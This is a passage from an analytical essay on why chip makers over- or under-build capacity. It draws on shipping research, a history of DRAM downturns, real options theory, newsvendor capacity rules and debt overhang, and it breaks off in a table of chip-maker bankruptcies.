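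Other research on shipping casts doubt on the second error, neglecting rivals. Jeon (2017), in *Learning and Investment under Demand Uncertainty in Container Shipping*, studied a trade with fewer and larger companies. In Jeon's model, firms don't know how demand behaves and revise their beliefs as new figures arrive. This is sensible, but it makes them invest more in booms and less in slumps, which helps explain the boom-and-bust pattern. A student thesis, *An analysis of irrational behaviour in container shipping*, applied tests like Greenwood and Hanson's to the same trade. It supported the idea that owners expect booms to last too long but rejected the idea that they neglect rivals, because heavy ordering did not predict poor returns reliably enough. The estimate did have the expected sign, so the sample may simply have been too small.

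### What carries over to chips

Ordinary DRAM resembles dry bulk shipping in the ways that matter most to the model. A fab, like a ship, takes years to build and costs little to run compared with its price. Its earnings depend on the industry's total capacity. Memory buyers also respond little to price in the short run, which is when failing to account for rivals does the most harm.

Hundreds of owners order dry bulk ships, while three companies make most of the world's DRAM, and each can see where the others are building. SK hynix is unlikely to overlook Samsung's expansion, but it may still misjudge how much Samsung will produce, because a building site reveals little about output. Samsung left P5 unfinished for almost two years, and converting old lines increases bit output without visible construction.

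Technology also matters more in chips than in shipping. A ten-year-old ship carries about as much coal as a new one, but a memory maker that stops buying new tools soon has higher costs per bit than its rivals. It may therefore have to invest even when it expects a glut. But customers want more bits almost every year, so chip gluts have usually passed within a year or two, while the shipping glut after the 2008 boom lasted most of a decade.

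Nobody can repeat the main test for the chip industry, because companies seldom sell working fabs, so there is no market price from which to calculate returns. The argument that chip makers make the same mistakes as shipowners therefore rests on the similarity of the two industries and the record of past downturns.

The model fits foundries least well. TSMC raises its prices little in a shortage, so it doesn't see the sharp price increases that set off a race to build memory factories. It also has no comparable competitor in making advanced processors whose expansion plans it could overlook. It can still misjudge demand, especially if its customers do so first.

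Shipowners built too much in good times, which counts against the suspicion that established chip makers are too cautious. If chip makers have the same habits, the record budgets of 2026 are a bigger worry than the restraint of 2024, and a manager who builds less than current prices seem to justify is correcting a common error. The shipping data can't show how much less to build, because chip making is a different industry.

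### Seven downturns

The annual totals in the table come from World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), which collects sales figures from chip companies. The prices are approximate. Each is for a DRAM chip that was common at the time, and they mix prices for immediate delivery with contract prices, so they are a better guide to the size of a fall than to exact price levels.

| Downturn | Worldwide chip sales | Price of a common DRAM chip | Main cause |
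|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | $26.0bn in 1984 to $21.5bn (−17%) | 64-kilobit: about $3 to under $1 | Computer boom ended as new capacity opened |
| 1996–98 | $144bn in 1995 to $126bn in 1998 (−13%) | 16-megabit: about $50 to under $3 | Overbuilding, then the Asian financial crisis |
| 2001 | $204bn in 2000 to $139bn (−32%) | 128-megabit: about $18 to about $1 | Collapse of demand |
| 2008–09 | $256bn in 2007 to $226bn in 2009 (−11%) | 512-megabit: about $6 in late 2006 to under $1 | DRAM overbuilding, then the global financial crisis |
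| 2011–12 | $300bn in 2011 to $292bn in 2012 (−3%) | 2-gigabit: about $5 in mid-2010 to under $1 | DRAM overbuilding and weak PC sales |
| 2018–19 | $469bn in 2018 to $412bn in 2019 (−12%) | 8-gigabit: about $8 to under $3 | Customers used up stocks as supply grew |
| 2022–23 | $574bn in 2022 to $527bn in 2023 (−8%) | 8-gigabit: about $4 in 2021 to $1.30 | Fall in demand after the pandemic |

Part of each price fall is ordinary progress, since manufacturers learn to make each bit of memory more cheaply every year. In the 1990s this lowered prices by roughly 30% a year. At that rate, the 16-megabit chip would have fallen from $50 at the end of 1995 to about $20 by the middle of 1998, but it actually sold for less than $3.

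One can distinguish overbuilding from falling demand by checking whether computer and phone sales were still growing and whether the downturn affected other kinds of chip as well as memory.

The slump that began in 1996 is the clearest case of overbuilding. DRAM had been scarce and very profitable from 1993 to 1995, so companies in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan built fabs. DRAM prices collapsed in 1996 even though PC sales grew by roughly 15% that year. Between 1995 and 1998, DRAM sales fell from about $41 billion to about $14 billion, while sales of all other chips rose by about $8 billion. The Asian financial crisis of 1997 and 1998 prolonged the slump but came too late to have started it.

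DRAM makers repeated the mistake a decade later. They expanded in 2006 and 2007, partly because they expected Microsoft's new Windows Vista to need much more memory, and by the end of 2007 the price of a common chip had fallen by about four-fifths, even though the world economy was still growing and PC sales were healthy. Memory makers were already losing money when the financial crisis hit in the autumn of 2008, and sales then fell in the rest of the chip industry too. Chip sales rose by about 32% in 2010, and DRAM makers expanded again. The next glut hardly shows in the industry's total sales, which were flat in 2011 and slightly lower in 2012. Demand for DRAM was disappointing in those two years because buyers were turning from PCs to tablets and phones, which used less of it, and floods in Thailand interrupted the supply of hard disks that PC makers needed. But the collapse in DRAM prices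 was far out of proportion to the weakness in demand.

Chip sales fell by almost a third in 2001, with declines in nearly every part of the market. Internet and telephone companies had bought equipment for traffic that did not come, then stopped buying. Overbuilding made the slump worse. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *2024 Factbook* (2024) records that US companies had completed major new plants between 1999 and 2001, and their spending on plant and research fell more slowly than their sales. TSMC's revenue fell by about a quarter, even though foundries work with named customers. Of the past slumps, this one most resembles the risk TSMC faces from AI, because its customers all overestimated demand at the same time.

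The 2022–23 downturn also began with a fall in demand, because people had already bought computers and phones during the pandemic. *Worldwide Silicon Wafer Shipments and Revenue Fall in 2023*, from SEMI, the trade association of the chip makers' suppliers, attributes the decline in wafer orders to weaker demand for finished products and to customers working through their stocks. Shipments of the main type of 12-inch wafer fell by 13%. Worldwide chip sales fell by 8% over the whole year, but the decline was steeper in the first half. In June 2023 sales were 17.3% lower than a year before, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association (2023). Memory sales fell by 28.9% over the year, while sales of logic chips rose by 1.1%, helped by the first orders of the AI boom.

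Worldwide sales of chipmaking equipment slipped only slightly in 2023, to $106.3 billion, according to SEMI. Chinese buyers made up for much of what others cut, and government subsidies helped raise sales in North America by 15%, but sales to Taiwan fell by 27%. The companies that later had to supply the AI boom were thus cutting back while others, mostly with older technology, kept ordering.

The causes of the 1985 and 2018–19 downturns are harder to separate. In 1984 computer makers ordered more chips than they needed, and their orders then fell sharply just as Japanese and American companies opened new capacity. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American companies, also partly blames Japanese competition and illegal dumping, meaning exports at unfairly low prices, for US companies' loss of 19 percentage points of world market share in the 1980s. Dumping may well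 have happened, but chip makers commonly sell below full cost in a glut, so low prices alone are weak evidence of a plan to ruin competitors.

In 2018 the large cloud companies had bought more memory than they could use immediately, so they paused their purchases. Memory sales fell by a third in 2019, although PC and phone sales were roughly flat and sales of other chips fell by only about 2%. The change in demand was modest, but supply was still growing after two years of heavy investment. Memory makers responded by cutting equipment spending sharply. Sales of chipmaking equipment to South Korea, the home of Samsung and SK hynix, fell by 44% in 2019, according to SEMI.

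A memory maker can reduce the risk of overbuilding by watching its rivals and building less itself. It has no such defence against a fall in demand, which can leave it with idle capacity even if every company in the industry has expanded carefully.

Demand is also hard to forecast, even over periods much shorter than the time it takes to build a factory. *Understanding Interactions Between Chip Architecture and Uncertainties in Semiconductor Supply and Demand* (Kanungo, Mubarik and colleagues, 2023) compared leading analysts' projections of annual chip revenue from 2018 to 2021 with actual revenue. The analysts made each projection in the middle of the year it covered, but were still wrong by $30 to $40 billion a year, or 5% to 10% of sales.

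Forecast errors during the AI boom have been far larger. In December 2025 WSTS (2025) expected memory sales of $295 billion in 2026. By June it expected $804 billion, and WSTS (2026) put sales of all chips at $1.51 trillion. By December its memory forecast had reached $1.02 trillion, according to IT之家's *WSTS预测：2026年全球半导体市场规模达1.8万亿美元* (2026). The forecast made a year earlier was too low by a factor of about three and a half. Most of that error was in price. A forecaster can be badly wrong about price and nearly right about quantity, and a memory maker's profit depends on both.

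### Whether three DRAM makers have tamed the cycle

Many investors and some managers have argued that this history no longer applies to DRAM, because too few companies are left to repeat it. In the mid-1990s about twenty companies made DRAM in quantity. Exits, mergers and bankruptcies reduced them to three large ones by 2013, when Micron completed its purchase of the failed Japanese company Elpida.

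The argument has a sound basis, as the earlier example shows. During the shortage the price is 70 and output is 60. Suppose a small firm that makes 3 chips adds 10 more, and nobody else builds. The price falls to 60, so the firm earns 20 on each new chip, or 200 in total, but 10 less on each old one, or 30 in total, for a net gain of 170. A firm that makes 20 chips would also earn 200 on 10 new ones, but it would earn 200 less on its old output, so it would gain nothing. A company with a third of the market therefore has to consider how new capacity lowers the price of its existing output in a way that twenty small companies do not.

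The 2019 downturn seemed to support this. Memory sales fell by a third, but all three companies stayed profitable for the year, which would have been remarkable in any earlier slump of that size.

In 2023 all three large DRAM makers made heavy losses. The price of a common DRAM chip had fallen by about two-thirds since 2021, and by TrendForce's count the industry's quarterly DRAM revenue dropped from about $26 billion in the spring of 2022 to less than $10 billion at the start of 2023. Gartner (2024) called the fall in memory revenue one of the worst in the industry's history. Flash storage, which has five or six large makers, did about as badly as DRAM, which suggests that having only three companies gave DRAM little protection.

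Defenders of the argument can fairly reply that the 2023 glut came mainly from a fall in demand. Even if three firms allow perfectly for one another's expansion, the price in the example will still be 10 if demand falls back before their fabs open. The glut therefore does not refute the claim that three companies overbuild less than twenty would, but it does refute the stronger claim that consolidation has made memory a steady business in which prices stay above cost.

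The companies' response is also mixed evidence. SK hynix and Micron began to reduce output in late 2022, but Samsung, the largest, did not do so until April 2023, and prices kept falling until the autumn. A company with deep reserves can gain by letting a slump continue while its rivals cut back, and it still has that incentive when there are fewer rivals. Still, no large memory maker went bankrupt, and according to WSTS, memory sales rose by 79.3% in 2024, to well above their 2022 level. By contrast, DRAM sales took about fifteen years to return to their 1995 level after the overbuilding of the 1990s.

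Consolidation may have made overbuilding less likely but shortages deeper when demand rises unexpectedly. If the December forecast is right, memory sales in 2026 will be eleven times those of 2023, a much bigger boom than a tamer cycle should produce. Much of the increase comes from AI demand that nobody planned for. In the 1990s, a shortage half as profitable would have led many new companies to build factories, whereas this time three companies recovering from large losses were slower to respond.

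## The value of waiting when an investment cannot be undone

A slow response to a shortage can be sensible even for a company with plenty of cash. Once a chip maker has spent $20 billion on a fab, it can't get the money back, but until then it can postpone the decision and learn more about demand. Economists began to calculate the value of being able to wait around 1980, and found it was often large enough that the usual rule for judging an investment gave the wrong answer.

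Under the usual rule, a company invests in a project if its net present value is positive, meaning that its estimated future profits, discounted to their value today, exceed its cost. Pindyck (1990) argued in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* that this rule is right only if the company can undo the investment or has to decide now or never. A company that could also build later holds something like a call option, the right to buy a share at a fixed price. Building uses up that option, so the option's value is part of the cost of building. This approach is now called real options theory, and Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck wrote the standard textbook on it in 1994.

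An investment in a fab is hard to undo, even though other chip makers could use the fab. Pindyck gives the example of a steel plant. Its owner could sell it to another steel company but would gain little, because a fall in demand for steel makes the plant worth less to every buyer.

### A fab worth 30 or 12

Suppose a fab costs $20 billion. If AI demand lasts, the fab's future profits will be worth $30 billion on the day the company commits to building it, and if not, $12 billion. The odds are equal. In billions of dollars, building now is worth

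0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 12 − 20 = +1

If the company waits a year and learns which case it is in, it builds only in the good case. At a discount rate of 10%, waiting is worth

0.5 × (30 − 20) / 1.1 ≈ 4.5

The company should wait, even though building now would make money on average. Waiting remains better unless the delay cuts the value of the good outcome from 30 to below 22.2. If delay costs nothing except interest, the company should build now only if it is at least 90% sure of the good outcome.

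A contract that removes the risk may not change the decision to wait. Pindyck shows this for a factory that can sell its output in advance at the expected price. In the fab example, a customer might offer terms that make the fab worth exactly 21, its average value. The company would then be sure of earning 1 but would give up an option worth 4.5. To justify building now, the contract would have to make the fab worth more than 24.5.

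Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, showed that the possibility of bad news is a company's only reason to wait. In the example, waiting avoids a loss of 8 in the bad case, which is worth 4 at even odds. It costs the company about 0.45, because the profit from the good case arrives a year later. The size of the good outcome matters only because it changes this cost of delay. Even if the good outcome were 100 instead of 30, the company would do slightly better to wait. With the good outcome at 30, the company should build at once if the bad outcome were 19.5 instead of 12.

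Bernanke's result holds even for an investor who enjoys gambling. But it requires the uncertainty to shrink soon, because a company that would learn nothing by waiting another year has no reason to wait.

Bernanke used the theory to explain why investment stops and then surges. In one example, a country that imports energy faces a new cartel of energy exporters that may not last. Investors can build machines that use a lot of energy or ones that save it. Either kind would earn something and idle money earns nothing, but at first they build neither. Once the cartel has lasted long enough to look permanent, they spend everything they have saved on energy-saving machines. Chip makers' spending between 2023 and 2026 looked similar, though rising prices would also have caused a surge.

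### The rule when the value keeps changing

In reality, uncertainty about a fab does not end after a year. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, solved the problem for a project whose value V changes unpredictably all the time. The company can pay a fixed cost I at any moment to receive V. Three numbers determine how long it should wait:

- σ is the volatility, roughly the size of a typical yearly change in V.
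- r is the interest rate.
- δ is the payout rate, the share of the project's value that a company gives up for each year it delays. It includes missed profits and can include the effect of rivals' expansion.

Before the company builds, its option is worth a × V^β, where a is a constant and β is a number greater than 1. Let V* be the value at which the company should build. At that point the option must be worth exactly what the company gets by using it, so a × V*^β = V* − I. The two sides must also rise at the same rate as V rises, or the company could gain by building slightly earlier or later. This gives β × a × V*^(β−1) = 1. Together the two conditions give the rule:

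V*/I = β / (β − 1)

The value of β follows from the requirement that holding the option must earn a normal return:

β = 1/2 − (r − δ)/σ² + √[((r − δ)/σ² − 1/2)² + 2r/σ²]

If r and δ are both 4% and volatility is 20%, β is 2, so the company should wait until the fab is worth twice its cost. At 40% volatility, β is about 1.37 and the fab must be worth 3.7 times its cost. Under the usual rule, the fab would only have to be worth its cost in both cases.

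The required ratio falls quickly as delay becomes more expensive. The table keeps the interest rate at 4%.

| Share of value lost per year of delay (δ) | Required V/I at 20% volatility | Required V/I at 40% volatility |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| 8% | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| 20% | 1.1 | 1.5 |

Nobody can observe the value of an unbuilt fab, so these ratios are a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size. Pindyck considers 20% to 30% a conservative estimate of volatility for many projects, and the value of a memory fab probably varies more than that. Memory makers are very unlikely to wait until a fab is worth nearly four times its cost, which suggests that delay usually costs them much more than 4% a year.

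The cost of delay also changes over the cycle. After a slump, a company with idle lines loses little by postponing a new fab. In a shortage, a year's delay is expensive because the next few years may be the most profitable of the fab's life. δ is constant in the formula, but the same reasoning suggests that a company should hold back in 2023 and build quickly in 2026, even if it is equally unsure about the distant future in both years.

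### Rivals who build first

The basic model has only one company, which can wait without losing its place in the market. McDonald and Siegel recognized that high-technology companies often cannot, because competitors copy a new product and compete the profits away. Grenadier (2002) modeled several firms that invest in the same market and take account of each other's plans. Competition removed most of the value of waiting, and the firms invested when a project was worth barely more than its cost.

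Competition can still discourage building in another way. Suppose that in the good case rivals also build, which reduces the fab's value from 30 to 24, while its value in the bad case remains 12. Building now then loses 2 on average. Each company will want a higher price before it builds, because rivals' new fabs will shorten any period of high prices but won't make a slump milder. Customers may see the same reluctance to build, even though no company gains much by waiting.

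The argument for waiting is stronger for TSMC than for the memory makers. TSMC has no comparable competitor in advanced processors, so it risks losing few customers by waiting a year. A memory maker that waits may find that its two rivals have built the capacity instead. *The Chicken Game and the Amplified Semiconductor Cycle* (Lee, 2015) describes a "mad race to expand capacity" among DRAM makers before prices crashed in 2008. The companies preferred not to cut back even while prices were plunging. More companies made DRAM then than now, so the three that remain may have more freedom to wait.

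*Can Greater Uncertainty Hasten Investment?* (Mason and Weeds, 2005) finds that greater uncertainty can even speed up investment in a model with two firms, where the first to invest has an advantage but also gains when the other follows. Firms may also build early for a separate reason, to deter rivals.

Competing investors can also pause when results are slow to arrive. *Racing with a rearview mirror* (Klein, Marlats and Ménager, 2026) models a research race in which investors learn the results of their spending only after a delay. They want to see those results before spending more, but fear that someone else will win first. They alternate between periods of falling investment and complete breaks, and the breaks disappear if results arrive quickly enough. Chip makers face a similar dilemma while their last round of fabs is unfinished, although a fab is not a research project.

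### Long construction times

In the basic model, a company that hears good news can build and start selling at once. A chip maker that waits for good news still needs three to five years to reach full output, and by then the shortage may have ended. In a model published in 1996, Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange showed that long construction times can reverse the usual effect of uncertainty, which is to encourage waiting. *Investment and Uncertainty With Time to Build* (Marmer and Slade, 2018) explains why. A company that delays misses part of any boom, and loses more the bigger the boom is. If it builds, its possible losses are limited if it can abandon or postpone the project when the market turns out badly.

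The fab example shows why both parts are necessary. Suppose a year's delay reduces the good outcome by a quarter, and the company can always recover 10 by using the fab for something else. With outcomes of 30 and 12, building now is worth 1 and waiting is worth 1.1, so the company narrowly prefers to wait. Now suppose demand becomes more uncertain, so the outcomes are 40 and 2, with the same average. In the bad case the company would recover 10 instead of accepting 2. Building now is worth 5 and waiting is worth 4.5, so the company builds. If it could not recover the 10, building now would be worth only 1 and it would wait. It would also wait if delay cost nothing but interest, because waiting would then be worth 9.1.

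A chip maker can recover some of its investment if demand slumps for only one product, since a memory line can switch from HBM to ordinary DRAM, but far less if demand slumps for all memory.

Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello (2000), in *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice*, calculated how construction time changes the effect of uncertainty on a company like an electric utility. When a plant took one year to build, greater uncertainty made the company build later and choose a larger plant. When a plant took eight years, uncertainty had much less effect, and for plausible figures it made the company build slightly earlier and choose a smaller plant. But a utility has to meet demand and bears a cost when it falls short. In a chip shortage, customers bear most of the cost and memory makers even profit, so chip makers have less reason to hurry than this model implies.

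When construction takes long enough, some uncertainty encourages investment but a lot of uncertainty discourages it. Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, found this by simplifying Bar-Ilan and Strange's model enough to solve it exactly. The longer the delay, the wider the range of uncertainty that encourages investment. A fab's construction time lies between the two cases that Bar-Ilan and colleagues studied, so we can't tell from theory alone whether uncertainty about AI demand makes a chip maker build later or sooner.

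### What a year of waiting teaches

The 4.5 in the fab example depends on the company learning the truth within a year. Suppose instead that it receives a signal, such as its customers' latest budgets, that is right 70% of the time. After a good signal, the fab is worth 24.6 on average, and waiting is worth about 2.1. Waiting is still better than building now if the signal is right more than about 57% of the time. If delay also reduces the good outcome by a tenth, that threshold rises to about 68%.

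Chip makers probably get weaker signals than that about the years that matter. A fab approved today will earn most of its money from about the fourth year onwards, but next year's orders mainly show next year's demand. Even after enormous spending on data centres in 2025, Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, still counted uncertainty about future AI demand among the risks to the wider economy.

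A company has good reason to delay if it will soon learn something specific, such as whether customers will adopt a product. General doubt about AI in the 2030s is a poor reason to wait, because the same doubt will remain next year, though it may be a reason not to build at all.

### Evidence from screens and copper

The closest test to chipmaking comes from liquid-crystal displays, which also require expensive plants and have a strong price cycle. *Investment in High-Tech Industries* (Huisman, Kort and Plasmans, 2007) uses eight years of quarterly prices and costs from one of the five largest manufacturers, and the dates of its decisions to build five plants between 1999 and 2004. The standard option rule, which treats prices as a random walk, supported only two of the five decisions and predicted a loss for the last two plants. A second model, in which the next price depends on where the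 industry is in its cycle, supported all five.

The test shows that a company building during a slump it expects to end may look reckless by the standard rule. But the second model's perfect score overstates its accuracy. The actual quarter of the decision was a good time to build for only two of the five plants, and the nearest good time was one or two quarters away for the other three. Huisman and colleagues also fitted the model to price data up to 2006, which the managers did not have when they decided. The model leaves out rivals and construction time, the two complications that matter most for chips.

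Copper mines provide a larger sample. Marmer and Slade collected the opening dates of 340 American mines that opened between 1835 and 1986, and assumed that each took two years to build. They compared the years in which owners decided to build with the three years before each decision, and measured uncertainty by how much copper prices had recently fluctuated. Owners were more likely to build when prices were more uncertain. Based on the published estimates, a typical increase in uncertainty raised the chance of a decision to build from about 25% to 29% in their sample. The effect was still positive when they assumed that construction took one or three years. This is good evidence that the reversal can happen in practice, but a mine owner sells at a world price and seldom has to consider how two large rivals will respond.

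*Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment*, a study of Canadian copper mines, rejected the usual net-present-value rule and found that option theory explained the timing and size of investments well. The two mining studies are compatible, because owners can require a margin above cost before they build, as the Canadian results suggest, without becoming more hesitant when uncertainty grows.

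Most studies of whole companies support the standard prediction, according to Marmer and Slade. Leahy and Whited's *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment* (1996), for example, found that American manufacturers invested less when uncertainty was greater, as irreversibility would imply. Marmer and Slade also point out that a company's yearly investment combines many small decisions, while the construction-time model concerns one large project. Studies of oil wells and refinery expansions, which are quicker or smaller projects, also tend to find that uncertainty causes delay. Results for condominiums and new oil fields are mixed.

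A new fab is a large, slow investment, more like an oil field than an oil well. Converting an existing line is a smaller and quicker decision, so uncertainty is more likely to delay it. Yet Samsung favoured conversion over new capacity in 2024, when future AI demand was very unclear. Conversion requires less money and means forecasting demand less far ahead, which may have mattered more than the value of waiting.

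### Buying time by building in stages

A chip maker can commit to a new fab in stages. It can buy land and obtain permits, erect the building later, and order most of the tools last. Majd and Pindyck (1985), in *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions*, analysed projects of this kind, in which a company pays in steps and each payment buys the option to make the next one. The company earns nothing until the project is finished, but it can change its plans as news arrives.

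The gain depends on how much the company has to spend before the news arrives. In TSMC's application for tax relief on a possible fab in Brazos County, Texas, buildings and property make up about 38% of the planned cost, or roughly 8 out of 20 in the fab example. Suppose the company spends 8 on the building now and decides about the tools in a year, when the rest will cost 12 in today's money. In the good case it finishes on time, and in the bad case it can stop. The plan is worth

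−8 + 0.5 × (30 − 12) = +1

Building in stages is no better here than committing to the whole fab at once, because even in the bad case the finished fab would be worth the 12 that the tools cost. If the bad outcome were 4, committing to the whole fab would lose 3 on average, while building in stages would still be worth 1. The staged plan also improves if the first step is cheaper. With the original outcomes, if the company spent only 2 at first, on land and preparation, the plan would be worth 4, almost as much as waiting, and the company would not fall a year behind.

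Chip makers build in stages, which explains some behaviour that otherwise looks inconsistent. TSMC has extra land in Arizona but no schedule for spending there, so it can expand quickly without being obliged to. Samsung halted work on its P5 fab, which saved cash during a weak period but left it short of space in the boom.

Investing in stages works less well when tools are scarce. If a company has to order lithography machines years ahead, it must make the most expensive decision before it has learned much about demand. The tool shortage of 2026 therefore weakened the case for waiting and gave companies a reason to reserve machines they weren't yet sure they would need.

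### Caution without a memory

None of the formulas includes a company's history, so a firm founded last year, with no past losses and no managers who remember a glut, would wait in the fab example for the same reason as Samsung or TSMC. If delay cost it only interest, believing the bad outcome slightly more than 10% likely would be enough reason to wait. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI might affect the economy, similarly assumes that uncertainty about returns slows AI investment as a whole, including investment in fabs, although the model has a single planner for all of society and no history of chip gluts.

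Past downturns can still affect the decision through managers' estimates. A manager who has seen memory prices fall by two-thirds may expect prices to be more volatile, or a bad outcome to be worse, than a newcomer would, and this would justify more caution under the rule. But a newcomer could read the same price history and reach the same estimate. TSMC's flat budget in 2024 and Samsung's halted fab are therefore weak evidence that living through old gluts influenced managers. The evidence would be stronger if, among companies that faced the same market and rivals, those that had lived through worse downturns built less.

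## Unequal losses: idle factories, debt and bankruptcy

A chip maker that decides to stop waiting still has to choose how much to build. Its demand forecast will almost certainly be wrong, so it has to compare the cost of building too much with the cost of building too little. The standard method is the newsvendor rule, named after a seller who has to buy the morning's newspapers before knowing how many customers will come.

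### The newsvendor rule

Suppose a chip sells for 100. Its materials cost 10, and the capacity to make it costs 40, which the company pays in advance and can't recover. If the company builds one unit of capacity too few, it misses a profit of 100 − 10 − 40 = 50 (Cu). If it builds one unit too many, it loses the 40 it spent on that unit (Co).

Managers think demand could be anything from 80 to 160 chips, with every figure equally likely. The first 80 units of capacity will certainly find buyers. The 100th unit will find one 75% of the time, so on average it earns 0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 40 = 27.5. The 140th will find one only 25% of the time and loses 17.5 on average. The company should keep adding capacity until the next unit earns nothing on average. If F is the chance that capacity is enough to meet demand, that happens when (1 − F) × Cu = F × Co, which gives the rule:

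F = Cu / (Cu + Co)

*Quantum Monte Carlo methods for Newsvendor problem with Multiple Unreliable Suppliers* (2024) calls the right-hand side the "critical ratio". Here it is 50/90, or about 56%, so the company should build capacity for 124 units. If the price rises to 250, a missed sale costs 200 while an idle unit still costs 40, so the ratio rises to 83% and the best capacity to 147 units.

The best capacity also depends on the shape of the demand forecast. *Contingent Penalty and Contingent Renewal Supply Contracts in High-Tech Industry* (2021) calculates it for demand made up of a known base plus an uncertain extra amount that is usually small but occasionally very large. With a base of 80 and an average extra of 40, average demand is 120, as before. The best capacity is then 112 at a price of 100 and 152 at a price of 250. A small chance of enormous demand is therefore worth little to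 a company with ordinary margins and a lot to one with very high margins.

A mildly cautious company gives up little expected profit, but the resulting shortages can be very expensive for its buyers. At a price of 250, a company that builds 124 units can expect to earn only about 3% less than one that builds 147, but its customers will run short 44% of the time instead of 17%.

### What the rule implies at 2026 margins

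A company's gross margin gives a rough lower limit for its critical ratio. If all its production costs were capacity costs, the ratio would equal the gross margin. But some of its production costs are for materials, which the company doesn't have to buy for an idle line, so the true ratio is higher.

TSMC's gross margin was 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026 (박, 2026). SK hynix (2026) reported an operating profit of KRW 83.3 trillion on revenue of KRW 104.6 trillion, a margin of 80% after research and office costs. Micron's operating margin in its 2026 financial year was about 76%. At these margins, TSMC should build enough capacity to meet demand in at least two out of three cases, and SK hynix in at least four out of five.

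The rule understates the case for building in one respect, because it treats unused capacity as worthless, like yesterday's newspapers. A fab that is idle this year can sell chips in the next upturn, so the loss on an unneeded unit of capacity is less than its full price. But 2026 margins are a poor guide to margins over a fab's whole life, because prices will probably fall before a new memory fab is full, and new tools cost more than the older ones in the companies' accounts.

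Most of the 2026 shortage results from decisions companies made when their margins were lower. TSMC's gross margin was about 56% in 2024, when it held its spending flat. Under the simple rule, that margin still justifies building for somewhat more than the middle forecast of demand. TSMC may have done so and still built too little because its forecast was too low, as its published forecasts have been. But if companies built less than their own forecasts justified, something the simple rule leaves out must explain why.

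The example leaves out the financial damage that a glut does to memory makers. A company with 147 units of capacity and a price of 250 still makes a profit of more than 13,000 even if demand turns out to be only 80.

### A glut that takes the price with it

The simple rule assumes that the price stays the same whether chips are scarce or plentiful. Suppose instead that the price is 250 when demand meets or exceeds capacity, but drops to 20 when capacity exceeds demand, and that the companies then share the sales in proportion to their size. Each company builds the amount that earns it the most, given what the others build. The result depends on how many companies there are.

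| Owners of the capacity | Total capacity | Chance of a shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Many small companies | 149 | 14% |
| Three equal companies | 112 | 60% |
| One company | 80 | almost 100% |

The threat of a price collapse doesn't restrain small companies, because each has little other output to protect. This is why the twenty DRAM makers of the 1990s built so freely. A company that owns all the capacity risks its entire revenue by building one unit too many, so it builds only for the lowest demand it can imagine. When three companies share the market, their caution falls between these two extremes.

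This is a good explanation for caution among the three large DRAM makers, but it is hard to distinguish from market power. A company that fears a glut and one that wants high prices would both limit expansion, for nearly the same reason.

The argument is weaker for TSMC, because its prices move less. In Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, Ben Thompson argues that a foundry takes more risk than almost any other kind of business, because its costs hardly fall when orders do and spare capacity could weaken its pricing for years. He is right about costs, but the claim about pricing has less support, since TSMC's customers had few alternative suppliers in the last slump. Its revenue fell by about 9% in 2023, while its gross margin fell only from about 60% to 54%.

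### Losses that endanger the company

The newsvendor rule also treats a loss of 2,000 as twice as bad as a loss of 1,000. That is reasonable until the loss is large enough to bankrupt the company. Bankruptcy causes further losses because customers move to suppliers they expect to survive, engineers find other jobs, and the company may have to sell tools for much less than they would earn in a working fab.

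Suppose the company in the example with a price of 100 also has to pay its lenders 3,000. With 124 units of capacity, it will fail if demand is below about 89, which has a probability of 11%. If failure destroys a further 2,000 of value, the best capacity falls from 124 to about 115, and the chance of failure falls to 5%. Debt makes the company more cautious in this example, but it still builds more than 90% of the capacity given by the simple rule.

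Debt can also make a company less cautious about expanding. Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. If a company is likely to fail anyway, its owners may gain from building another big fab, because they would keep most of the profit in a boom while the lenders bore most of the loss in a slump. The threat of bankruptcy therefore restrains healthy companies more reliably than companies close to failure.

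After a slump, debt can stop a company from building even when building is clearly worthwhile. Economists call this debt overhang, and Stewart Myers gave the classic account of it in 1977. Suppose a memory maker owes $30 billion, but its fabs are worth only $20 billion. New equipment would cost $10 billion and add $14 billion to the company's value. If the shareholders paid for it, the company would be worth $34 billion, but the lenders would have first claim on $30 billion of that. The shareholders would spend $10 billion to end up with $4 billion, so they refuse.

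Both sides would gain if the lenders reduced the debt to $22 billion. The shareholders would then keep $12 billion and would be willing to invest, while the lenders would get $22 billion instead of $20 billion. But the lenders would find it hard to agree, because each would prefer the others to take the reduction.

Heavy debt can keep a chip maker from investing during a slump, a problem known as debt overhang. A fab takes years to build, so the companies best placed for a boom are often those that kept building through the slump before it. A careful manager may therefore keep debts low and hold more cash than the business seems to need, which economists call precautionary saving.

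SK hynix gives almost exactly this reason for holding cash. In March 2026 its chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, set a goal of KRW 100 trillion in net cash (cash minus debt). According to Bizhankook's *SK Hynix CEO Kwak Noh-jung*, he called cash "excellent insurance" against an uncertain market and said the company needed it to keep investing steadily through cycles like past ones. A shareholder complained that the dividend was too small for a company earning so much. The Asia Business Daily's *SK hynix* reported that in April the company told analysts it wanted to be able to invest for the long term "regardless of market conditions".

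Saving of this kind could have slowed fab construction, but only briefly. SK hynix had net cash of about KRW 12.7 trillion at the end of 2025, according to Digital Today. The company described its savings goal as long-term but had almost reached it by the end of September, even though it was also planning a shareholder payout of about the same size. Since then, the need to save can hardly have limited its construction budget. If the savings work as insurance in the way Kwak described, the company should be more willing to build in the next downturn.

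### Who failed, and why

Chip makers face a real danger of bankruptcy. The table lists the best-known failures and near-failures since 2001, along with the losses of 2023, which every large memory maker survived.

| Company | Debts or losses | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Hynix, 2001–05 | Debt of almost $14bn in 1999; net loss of about KRW 5tn in 2001 | Creditors took over most of the shares; the company survived |
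| Qimonda, 2009 | Net loss of about €1.5bn in the nine months to June 2008 | Insolvency; it never resumed production |
| Elpida, 2012 | Debts of about ¥448bn | Bankruptcy; Micron bought it in 2013 |
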